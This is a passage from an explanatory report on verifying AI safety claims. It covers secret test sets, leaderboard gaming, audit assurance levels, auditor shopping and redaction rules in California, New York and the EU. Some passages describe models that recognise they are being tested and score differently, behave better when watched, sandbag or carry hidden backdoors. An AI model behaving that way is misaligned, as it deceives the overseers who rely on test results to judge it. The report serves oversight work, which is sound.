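The bound depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm. On a test with 1,000 questions, increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 raises the bound by about 12%. With ordinary scoring, the gain from the majority-vote attack grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

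The bound guarantees that error grows slowly, but it is too loose to certify a difference of a point or two between safety scores. For 100 submissions on 1,000 questions, the expression comes to about 0.23, or 23 percentage points, even before multiplying by the constant. The mechanism did much better in practice. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, its scores showed only a small bias, while ordinary scores became badly inflated. Blum and Hardt also took 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition and scored them with a version that sets its own margin. The resulting ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, so honest participants would have lost little.

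Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) addresses the problem of a participant who enters under several names. Blum and Hardt had suggested running a separate Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each participant. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) found an attack that seriously biases the original mechanism and showed that adding random noise defeats it. The noisy version also has a better error bound, which shrinks roughly as 1/n<sup>0.4</sup> instead of 1/n<sup>0.33</sup>. In an assurance report, however, the noise could give two equally safe models different published scores.

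A more serious problem is that the Ladder never publishes a worse score. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the method assumes researchers care only whether a model beats the previous best. Buyers and regulators, however, care how the model on sale performs. If the developer in the example released a fourth version that failed on 4% of requests, the published figure would still be 1.5%.

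The Ladder therefore seems better suited to the feedback developers get before release. The test holder could then score the released model once, on questions not used for feedback, and publish the result whether it was better or worse. Kaggle already does something similar, using part of its hidden data for the running leaderboard and a separate part for the final ranking.

### When a finer score means something

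Publishing less protects the test, but it also makes models harder to compare. For a model that refused 985 of 1,000 requests, the usual approximation to the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.985 × 0.015 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0075

or about 0.75 percentage points either way. Rounding the score to the nearest half point moves it by at most 0.25 points, so readers lose little. A second decimal place would be meaningless.

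The same goes for small gaps between models. Suppose a second model refused 980 of the same 1,000 requests. The evidence for the first model is strongest if the second model also failed on all 15 requests that the first failed on. The two models would then differ on five requests, all in the first model's favour. If they were equally safe, a split at least that lopsided would happen about one time in 16, so even in this case the evidence that the first is safer is weak.

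Coarse grades hide large differences between models. Under the 2% reference in the table above, a model with 1.1% violations and another with 2.9% would both get "Good", although the second breaks the rules more than twice as often. On AILuminate's 12,000 prompts, they would have 132 and 348 violations, a gap far larger than chance could explain. But models with 0.99% and 1.01% would get different grades because of two or three replies. In one set of results for 39 systems, MLCommons graded none "Excellent" and only three "Very Good" for safety, so the other 36 shared three grades. A buyer choosing among those 36 would learn much more from a percentage.

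Grading mistakes also limit how precise a score can be. If an automated grader wrongly flagged 1% of safe refusals, the model with 15 real failures would appear to have about 25, and adding more questions would not correct the error. MLCommons warns that the error rates of the grader in its draft jailbreak test are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. Reporting such a grader's scores to a decimal place can imply more precision than they have.

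### Replacing the questions and checking them for mistakes

Test holders can replace questions before they stop being useful. MLCommons has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set or use to look for leaks. If a model refused 985 of 1,000 old requests but only 970 of 1,000 fresh ones, chance probably wouldn't explain the gap. Either the old requests had leaked or the fresh ones were harder. Running an older open-weight model on both sets would help tell which, because its weights were fixed before anyone used the fresh requests. If its score fell just as much, the fresh set would be harder.

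The same models can link scores from one year to the next. A test holder that replaces half of its questions can rerun a few open-weight models and publish how much their scores changed. It can't always do this with closed models, because developers withdraw old versions.

Critics of secret tests complain that nobody outside can check them for mistakes. A badly worded prompt or a wrong grading rule could lower every model's score for years. Developers of closed models are well placed to notice, because the prompts pass through their computers, but a developer that complained about a prompt would be admitting that it had read the test. Gray Swan publishes a changelog and invites people to report errors. This helps with odd-looking results, but readers can't report a badly worded question they have never seen.

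One remedy is to publish retired questions. MLCommons owns AILuminate's prompts and has reserved the right to release them under a public licence. If it did, outsiders could find out what earlier scores had measured, but too late for anyone who had already relied on them. Some prompts will never be safe to release, and MLCommons does not disclose the specific attacks in its jailbreak test.

Outsiders could check AILuminate earlier by examining its practice set, without seeing the secret prompts. MLCommons drew both sets at random from one pool, so mistakes should be about equally common in each. Suppose outsiders examined the 1,200 public prompts and found 24 bad ones, or 2%. If those 1,200 are a fair sample, the outsiders could estimate that between about 1.2% and 2.8% of the secret prompts are bad. This would usefully supplement MLCommons' own checks. According to Ghosh and colleagues,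 15 volunteers each looked at 30 to 50 prompts for realism, or at most 750 prompts in total across four languages.

None of this helps outsiders check the secret grader. MLCommons could publish the grader's error rates on a sample of replies that people had also graded, without saying which models the grader uses.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may detect that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions. AILuminate uses artificial prompts and a single exchange, whereas a real person might spend an hour leading up to a dangerous request. Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests. In one that ended in late November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. The contestants' attacks are probably more varied than a supplier's, but people trying to win prizes don't behave quite like criminals or ordinary users.

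A model's guess about the purpose of a test can greatly change its score. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* describes an experiment that OpenAI published in November 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that a test was checking whether it respected warnings, but only 18% of the time when told that the same test was checking whether it resisted prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI reads). OpenAI has also found that each new generation of its models suspects more often that it is being tested.

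In OpenAI's study, all six models looked less safe in tests than they were in real use. Another developer's models might look safer in tests, for instance if they behave better when they think somebody is checking. OpenAI could measure the gap because it had records of how its models behaved in real use. An outside test holder usually has no such records, so it can't tell readers whether a score of 985 out of 1,000 is too high or too low for ordinary use.

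## Stating how much was checked: assurance levels and ratings

Readers can learn how much an assessor saw even if they can't see a secret test's questions, the model's replies or the developer's records. Accountants show this by attaching a level of assurance to each conclusion, and SOC 2 reports and Common Criteria certificates have comparable labels for computer security. In January 2026 researchers published three sets of levels or ratings for AI.

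### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000, the accounting standard for reports on subjects other than company accounts, offers two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. Suppose an assessor checks a developer's statement that its model refused 985 of 1,000 dangerous chemistry requests. For reasonable assurance, the assessor gives an opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the assessor says only that it found nothing to suggest the statement is materially wrong.

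Limited assurance takes less work. Under the standard that the Malaysian Institute of Accountants adopted, the practitioner may examine fewer items, rely more on asking staff, and do little or no testing of the company's internal controls. This can greatly affect what the practitioner finds. Suppose the developer's graders counted 985 refusals, but ten of those were harmful replies, so the true number of refusals is 975. An assessor who regraded a random 50 of the 985 would have a 59% chance of missing all ten errors. Regrading 300 would cut that chance to about 3%. In either case, an assessor who missed them could truthfully say that nothing had come to its attention, so readers need to know how many replies it regraded.

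Even reasonable assurance leaves some risk of a wrong conclusion. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, explains that practitioners never reduce this risk to zero and so can't offer absolute assurance.

Limited assurance also covers a very broad range, from just above a level that makes a "clearly more than inconsequential" difference to readers' confidence to just below reasonable assurance. Practitioners can't normally put a number on the level of assurance, so the standard requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work done and to state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

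One report can give different levels of assurance for different claims. An assessor might offer reasonable assurance on the count of 985, which it can recheck, but only limited assurance that the model never saw the requests in training. Neither level makes up for bad criteria. If the 1,000 requests were too easy, the score would be meaningless even if the assessor regraded every reply.

### Four AI Assurance Levels

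Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. The levels describe how confident the auditor is in its conclusion rather than how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Access | Length | What auditors take on trust | Can they detect deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
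| AAL-1 (limited) | Queries to several model versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them | No |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; staff interviews | Months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Some cherry-picking, but not sophisticated fraud |
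| AAL-3 (high) | All models and training data; any process or decision | Years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most of it |
| AAL-4 (very high) | All of this, plus hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Continuous | That nobody has found an evasion technique unknown to the experts | Yes, apart from such techniques |

At AAL-1, auditors mainly run their own private tests. An auditor could check the chemistry claim by sending the model new requests, but would have to trust the developer's account of its own test. AAL-2 auditors rerun a sample of the developer's tests and look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They also check that the model they tested is the one on sale. They might discover that the developer had tried 27 variants and reported the best, if it hadn't hidden the other 26 from them.

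AAL-3 auditors would follow major decisions as the company made them and track its computing power to look for undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 would use methods from arms control. Several independently chosen teams would inspect sites unannounced, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

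In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. AAL-1 resembles the outside testing that developers already used, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, with investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if much larger investments began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, were $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

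Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors at both levels assume that the company isn't actively lying. They can expose carelessness, which may be more common than fraud, but their reports offer little to a reader who suspects it. Some developers have since let outside assessors work inside the company, but AAL-3 would also require that assessors have the authority to examine anything.

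### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* is narrower and covers what an outside evaluator gets when testing a model for dangerous abilities. It divides this into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries only, including to versions without safety training | System prompt, topics in the training data, main facts about safeguards | At least 20 business days |
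| AL2 | Adds further training of the model, and the probabilities it assigns to possible next words | Adds details of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full access to the model's internal calculations | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

The paper matches these levels to the phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It judges that developers can clearly achieve AL2. But the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week, which would have been too little time for AL1 even with full AL2 access to the model.

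Reports should separately list the level a developer offered on each of the three dimensions, because more of one doesn't fully make up for less of another. Even with the whole training dataset, an evaluator limited to queries will struggle to find a hidden backdoor in a model, and an evaluator with only a week can't read thousands of pages of internal reports.

Level 1 in this access scheme (AL1) differs from level 1 in Brundage and colleagues' scheme (AAL-1). They illustrate AAL-1 with a three-week evaluation, which is 15 business days, fewer than AL1 requires. AAL-1 also includes the model's raw scores for possible next words, which the access scheme treats as deeper access than AL1 provides. An assessor that wrote only "level 1" could therefore mislead readers unintentionally, so it should name the scheme and, preferably, list what it had access to.

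### Rating a system by its weakest stage

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, combine access and quality in one rating:

1. Inadequate access to carry out the assessment.
2. Adequate access, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets baseline expectations, but without evidence of best practice.
4. The system meets best practice and state-of-the-art standards.

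The assessor divides the system's life into five stages, from deciding what to build to monitoring it in use. The stages contain 41 topics, such as data collection and maintenance. Each topic gets two grades, one for the developer's process and one for the outcome, for a total of 82. The grades run from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"). The assessor bases the process grades on interviews and the outcome grades on data, code and documents.

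If lack of access prevents the assessor from grading any topic, the whole stage gets a rating of 1. Otherwise, if m is the lowest grade in the stage,

stage rating = the smaller of m + 1 and 4

The overall rating is the lowest rating given to any stage. Suppose the developer of the chemistry model refuses to show the assessor its training data and has no procedure for withdrawing a harmful version.

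| Stage | Lowest grade | Stage rating |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and problem | 3 | 4 |
| Data | None possible, because the developer withheld the data | 1 |
| Modelling | 3 | 4 |
| Testing | 2 | 3 |
| Deployment and monitoring | 1 (no withdrawal procedure) | 2 |
| **Overall** | | **1** |

If the developer then opens its data and the lowest data grade is 3, the data stage rises to 4 and the overall rating to 2. Adding a basic withdrawal procedure, even an untested one, could raise the overall rating to 3. For a 4, the developer would also have to raise every grade in testing and deployment to at least 3.

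This rule stops a developer from hiding a serious weakness behind many strengths. A system with 81 grades of 4 and a single 1 would average 3.96, but its overall rating would be 2. However, a system with 82 grades of 1 would also get a 2. Kim and colleagues' report template addresses this drawback by including the stage ratings and a chart of every grade. The top rating is rather generous, since a system with nothing above "intermediate" (grade 3) qualifies as state of the art.

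If "inadequate access" is published as a rating, a developer can't avoid a rating by refusing access. But this rating could also hide bad news. In the example, the first overall rating didn't show that the developer couldn't withdraw a harmful version. A developer that expected a 2 might withhold a document on purpose, hoping readers would assume a 1 meant a problem with paperwork. ISAE 3000 has a good rule that a practitioner who lacks evidence on one point but knows of a material misstatement on another must describe both.

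### How Kim and colleagues tested their prototype

Kim and colleagues tried their method on two real systems. One was a large company's tool for tagging business documents, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. They used the first pilot to design the grading scheme and to fill gaps in the interview questions before starting the second.

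The interviews showed that managers had pushed for the document tool because they wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Its intended users had not asked for it, and the company never deployed it. In the housing project, one user wanted to know what effect the model was having on people but had no way to find out.

Six specialists in AI assurance, auditing or governance also gave their opinions of the method after a short presentation. Most found it comprehensive and thought professionals could learn it easily. Three warned that assessors' skills and judgements might differ, and one of them said the resulting errors could be "quite severe". One found the method less suitable for general-purpose AI, which would include the chemistry model. Another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment.

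This is encouraging but weak evidence. The research team ran both pilots itself and collected no data, model results or documents on outcomes, so it tested only half of the grading scheme. If it collected none because it lacked access, a strict reading of the rules would have given both systems a 1. The specialists had seen a presentation but had not used the method. A useful next test would be to have two teams assess the same system separately and compare their grades, because readers can't compare ratings across systems if assessors disagree about a single system.

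### When the same label covers different things

An AAL-2 audit can cover one AI system or several. One company's audit might examine only its public chatbot, while another's might also examine internal research models that have no safety filters. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the risk that an auditor assesses the best-behaved system correctly but misses a more dangerous one. Similarly, a company may secure its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could then run the model without any of the safeguards.

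Their answer is to include a scope statement in every audit report, which should also say what the auditor had to assume to treat the systems it examined as typical of the company. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who reports on part of a subject should also consider whether the company is leaving out less favourable parts. The scope statement works only if people read it, and many will see only the label. Making the scope part of the label would help, as in "AAL-2, public chatbot only".

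### Shopping for a lenient assessor

Assurance levels describe how deeply an assessor looked, not how strict the assessor was. Suppose each of three assessors would independently pass a borderline system half the time. A developer that hired all three would have an 87.5% chance of at least one pass, and could publish only the best result. The published report could be entirely honest, but readers couldn't tell from its assurance level that there had been two other assessments.

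Accreditation is the usual remedy, and some US states have started work on it. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from a campaign group, describes the laws they passed in 2026. California is setting up a register of AI auditors, and only auditors on it will be allowed to offer or conduct AI audits. It is also convening working groups to write standards. Illinois requires annual independent audits of the most advanced developers, and Virginia is studying how to license auditors.

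A register will do little to curb leniency unless somebody checks the auditors' work. According to the same article, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off Enron's accounts, but that penalty came too late for anyone who had relied on them. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body that inspects audits and can revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one the United States created after Enron. They also want standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

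Auditors' financial independence may be harder to secure than their competence. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still want the client to hire it again. Other professions often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audited only leading AI developers, and charged each the same fee, would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, and call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes an independent body that would accredit and fund assessors.

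Accreditation does not guarantee that assessors know how to measure what matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* says it is still notoriously difficult to build AI tests that reliably measure what their designers intend. The center's companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. Official accreditation could make that worse by giving weak tests more authority than they deserve. Accreditation could still discourage developers from shopping around for assessors if it required assessors to register each engagement before starting work, because readers could then see how many assessors a developer had hired.

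### When a conclusion expires

An assurance level goes out of date when the findings behind it do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares audits of models, whole systems and company governance, and finds that model audits give the strongest direct evidence about dangerous abilities but go out of date fastest.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking the things that change fastest most often. Auditors would review slow-changing things such as safety culture once or twice a year and examine a new model when the company trained or released it. Software would continuously monitor the model's everyday behaviour. A material change to the system would suspend or downgrade its certificate until an auditor reviewed the system again.

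Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Financial auditors have materiality thresholds, but Brundage and colleagues note that AI auditors have not yet agreed on any. An auditor could set one for the chemistry claim by sending the model 1,000 comparable new requests every month and suspending the certificate if more than 25 got through. If the true failure rate stayed at 1.5%, chance alone would cause a suspension less than once in 100 months. If the rate doubled to 3%, the first monthly check would detect the change about four times in five. Smaller changes could go unnoticed for much longer, and the check would not cover new jailbreaks unless the auditor kept adding them to the requests.

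## Public and confidential versions of one report

Readers can learn from an assurance level how deeply an assessor looked, but not what the assessor saw. A developer can tell them more by preparing its report in two versions. The full version goes only to people bound to secrecy, such as a regulator, a reviewer or a large customer under contract. The developer cuts, summarises or rounds parts of it to make the public version.

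For the chemistry claim, the public version would have to omit the text of the 15 replies that got through, but it could state how many of them would have helped someone make a weapon. Readers would care a great deal whether that number was zero or ten, and the number alone would do little to help an attacker.

People who see only the public version can't tell whether it fairly represents the full one. Cryptography can prove that the published passages are unaltered from the full version, but not that the developer chose them fairly.

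### What SOC, Common Criteria and FIPS 140 reports make public

Companies that handle other companies' data often commission *System and Organization Controls* (SOC) reports, which accountants have produced since 2011, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*. A SOC 2 report covers a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. One control might be closing departing employees' accounts within a day. The report contains the auditor's opinion, a statement by management and a detailed description of the system. The more thorough "Type 2" version also lists each test the auditor ran and its result. The company may share the report only with customers, regulators and others who know enough to understand it, usually under a confidentiality agreement.

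A SOC 3 report presents the same kind of examination to the general public. It keeps the auditor's opinion, management's statement and a short outline of the system, but omits the tests and their results, which can hide small failures. Suppose the auditor checks 40 departed employees and finds that two kept their accounts for a week. If the auditor considers this too minor to change the opinion, both exceptions will appear in the SOC 2 report but not in the SOC 3 report, which will still show a clean opinion.

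Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart-card chips. The developer writes a *security target*, which sets out the threats the product should resist, its security functions and how thoroughly a laboratory must examine it. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against the target, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work. The public can read the certificate, a certification report and the security target. The laboratory's technical report, the design documents and the source code stay confidential.

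If the security target contains trade secrets, the developer can publish a sanitised version, often called a "security target lite". Under the scheme's rules, it may delete or paraphrase proprietary details, but it must keep whatever readers need to understand the product's security properties and the scope of the evaluation. This keeps the criteria public without revealing most of the evidence. An AI developer with a secret test would find this harder, because its test questions are part of its criteria. It could at least publish the types of request in the test, the share of each type and a few harmless examples.

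FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and a joint American and Canadian programme validates the results. The vendor must write a *non-proprietary security policy*, which the US standards agency NIST posts online with the certificate. In the current edition, FIPS 140-3, the policy has 12 prescribed sections on subjects such as algorithms, user roles, key handling and self-tests. The source code, detailed design and laboratory's test report stay confidential.

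The vendor writes this policy for publication from the start, so it contains no blacked-out passages that would make readers suspect an omission. The fixed sections partly make up for this, because a missing answer stands out and buyers can compare two modules heading by heading. AI reports could combine fixed headings with the Common Criteria rule that cuts must not obscure what the evaluators examined.

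### Nearly identical SOC 2 reports

A confidential version can be worthless without any outsider noticing. Delve is a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports. In March 2026 a group of anonymous former customers, writing as DeepDelver in *Delve*, alleged that the start-up wrote the tests and conclusions itself and that audit firms then rubber-stamped them. Their evidence included a leaked internal spreadsheet. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, they found that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical.

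Delve denies the allegations. Infinity Compliance reports that the company blamed a targeted cyberattack and misrepresentation of its internal data. Delve also said that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports, adding, "We have never signed an audit report." The law blog Workplace Privacy Report described the situation as still unfolding.

Shared wording alone would be weak evidence of fraud, since small companies that use the same compliance software will have many of the same controls. But Delve's denial doesn't fully answer the accusation that it wrote the conclusions for somebody else to sign.

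Whoever is right, the case shows that confidentiality can hide repetition across reports. A customer normally sees its own report and perhaps those of a few suppliers, so nobody outside could notice the repetition until a leak made hundreds of reports available to compare. Public SOC 3 versions would not have helped much, because honest ones also look alike. Somebody needs to compare many full versions, perhaps the oversight body that Brundage and colleagues want for AI auditors. That body would also need to watch for low-quality audits. Accountants told the Journal of Accountancy that vendors' promises of faster, cheaper reports could damage the credibility of SOC reports in general.

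### California's rules on redaction

AI developers in California now have legal duties when they redact a safety document. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

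A developer may redact these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The published version must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years.

Public safety would clearly justify removing the text of the 15 chemistry replies. The permitted grounds do not include embarrassment, and none of them would easily justify removing the number of times the developer ran the test.

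However, the developer decides which redactions are necessary. SB 53 doesn't require it to show the unredacted text to anyone, although the state's Attorney General could presumably demand it in an investigation. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. An employee responsible for managing these risks could report an improper redaction, and the law prohibits the developer from retaliating. This may be the most realistic way to discover a bad redaction, since few outsiders will ever see the text it covered.

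The rule also has a large gap because developers have to publish only summaries of their risk assessments. A summary can leave out a bad result without redacting anything, and the developer then doesn't have to explain the omission. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a serious omission, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

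California gets some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Because developers send only summaries, the state does not routinely see the full assessments either.

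There is little public evidence so far on how well the redaction rule works. Anthropic publishes risk reports with passages removed, and METR has reviewed confidential versions. From 2027 the state will publish an annual report on serious incidents, but the law doesn't require it to count or assess redactions.

The incident rules have already proved narrow. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. Most incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic damage.

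According to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent", while managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance. Singer, Bateman and colleagues are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify* (2026) because they see the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but they also want California to strengthen outside assessment and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. The Stanford criticism seems fair on redaction, because the law doesn't require anyone to compare the public and confidential versions of a report.

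### New York and Illinois

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, will take effect on 1 January 2027.

The redaction rule in New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost word for word the same as California's, with the same grounds, duty to describe and justify redactions, and five-year period. The New York State Senate's original text limited redactions for public safety to what the developer could reasonably predict, but the amended version has no such limit.

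New York will have more power to tighten the rule later. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive confidential summaries about internal use. It can also consider additional publication requirements, which could perhaps include making developers explain redactions in a standard form. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

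New York dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois will require annual audits of whether leading developers follow their own frameworks. Auditors would presumably need the unredacted frameworks to do this, so Illinois could get an independent reader of those documents, which California and New York lack. The audit duty starts only in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

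### Different versions for different readers in the EU

In the EU, officials can see much more than the public. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, with each item marked for one or more of three readers: the Commission's AI Office, national authorities, and "downstream" companies that build the model into their own products.

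For a model's size, for example, the AI Office can ask for the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, such as 7.3 × 10<sup>10</sup>. National authorities and downstream companies get only a range, in this case 50 to 100 billion. A company can use the range to estimate how much computing power it needs, while a competitor learns less about the design than it would from the more precise figure.

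Downstream companies should receive their items without having to ask. Officials must request theirs, state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what they strictly need. The developer keeps old versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model goes on the market. It should consider publishing some of the documentation but doesn't have to. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the training content.

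Under the Code's safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models must also give the AI Office a model report on the risks they assessed and the safeguards they chose, redacting only what national security law requires. They must publish a summary if the public needs the information to assess or reduce the risks. The summary may leave out sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would make the safeguards less effective.

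Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who receives this material to respect its confidentiality and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity. This makes it easier for developers to be open with officials. It could also make it harder for the AI Office to explain its concerns publicly if it finds a summary misleading.

The Code dates from July 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties only since August 2026. Outsiders can't check how closely the public summaries follow the model reports, because the reports are confidential. The AI Office could help by publishing general statistics, such as how often it has asked a developer to correct a summary.

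### When silence is bad news

Readers can draw conclusions from what a report omits. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. Suppose five developers have models that fail on 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of dangerous requests. Each developer knows its own rate, can disclose it for free and can't lie about it. Readers know the five rates but not which developer has which, so they assume that any silent developer has the average rate of those still silent.

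| Still silent | What readers assume about them | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 3% | The 1% and 2% developers |
| 3%, 4% and 5% | 4% | The 3% developer |
| 4% and 5% | 4.5% | The 4% developer |
| 5% | 5% | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. The best developers disclose because they don't want readers to take them for average. Each disclosure makes readers think less of the developers who remain silent, until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by disclosing.

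Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose that publishing the failure rate would also reveal a trade secret, and that to keep the secret, each developer would accept looking up to 1.2 percentage points worse than it is. When all five are silent, readers assume each has the average rate of 3%. The 1% developer then looks two points worse than it is, so it discloses. The other four average 3.5%, so the 2% developer looks 1.5 points worse than it is and discloses too.

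The remaining three developers have an average rate of 4%. Silence now makes the 3% developer look only one percentage point worse than it is. It prefers that to losing the secret, so it stays silent and the process stops. Readers can't tell whether a silent developer's rate is 3%, 4% or 5%.

This suggests that readers of AI reports should be more suspicious of a missing fact the fewer drawbacks there are to disclosing it. Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies nearly in full to the number of test runs, which a developer can publish with almost no drawbacks. Verrecchia's argument applies to the text of a dangerous reply, which even a developer with an excellent model would withhold.

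Unravelling also depends on readers knowing that the developer has the information. Readers can see when something has been redacted, but if the developer leaves a result out of a summary, they may not realize it exists and so can't infer anything from its absence.

### How suspicious a redaction should make a reader

Probability theory can put a number on this suspicion. Suppose 20% of the passages in full reports are unfavourable to the developer. Developers redact 90% of the unfavourable passages, and also 30% of the favourable ones, for good reasons such as security. The chance that a redacted passage is unfavourable is then

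(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

The redaction roughly doubles the reader's estimate of the chance that the hidden passage is unfavourable, from 20% to 43%, but the passage is still more likely to be favourable. If somebody polices redactions and developers redact only 35% of unfavourable passages, the chance falls to about 23%, barely above the original 20%. In a report with 100 passages, the numbers would be as follows.

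| | Without policing | With policing |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable passages redacted | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Favourable passages redacted | 24 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| Chance that a redacted passage is unfavourable | 43% | 23% |
| Unfavourable passages the public can read | 2 | 13 |

The last row probably matters most. Policing makes redactions less suspicious, but its main benefit is letting the public read 13 pieces of bad news instead of 2.

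A developer could also make its redactions look less suspicious by hiding more good news. If it redacted 90% of both kinds of passage, readers could infer nothing from a redaction, and the chance would go back to 20%. But the public could then read only 10 of the 100 passages. Whoever polices redactions should therefore object to unnecessary ones even when the hidden text is flattering. SB 53 already provides a basis for this, since it allows only redactions necessary on one of the permitted grounds.

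The more redactions a report has, the more likely it also is that at least one hides something unfavourable. If each redacted passage has a 23% chance of being unfavourable, and the passages are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is unfavourable is about 92%. The figure would be lower if several redactions covered the same result. Even so, a reader who can reasonably trust any single redaction shouldn't assume that all ten are harmless.

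These rates are invented, and the real ones may vary a lot across developers and subjects. Someone who had read both versions of several reports could estimate the real rates by counting how many redactions covered bad news, and could publish the count without revealing any of the hidden text.

A good redaction statement would let readers rely less on averages. It would give the kind of material removed, the reason, and whether the report's conclusions depend on it. SB 53 requires only the kind and the reason. For the chemistry report, a developer could comply by writing that it had removed "model outputs, to protect public safety". Readers would learn far more if the developer wrote that it had removed the text of 15 replies, that three of them contained workable instructions, and that its conclusion depends on its judgement that those three would not help an expert. A reader could then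 disagree with the conclusion without seeing the replies, though only someone who had read them could check that just three contained workable instructions.

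## Outside reviewers who see the confidential evidence

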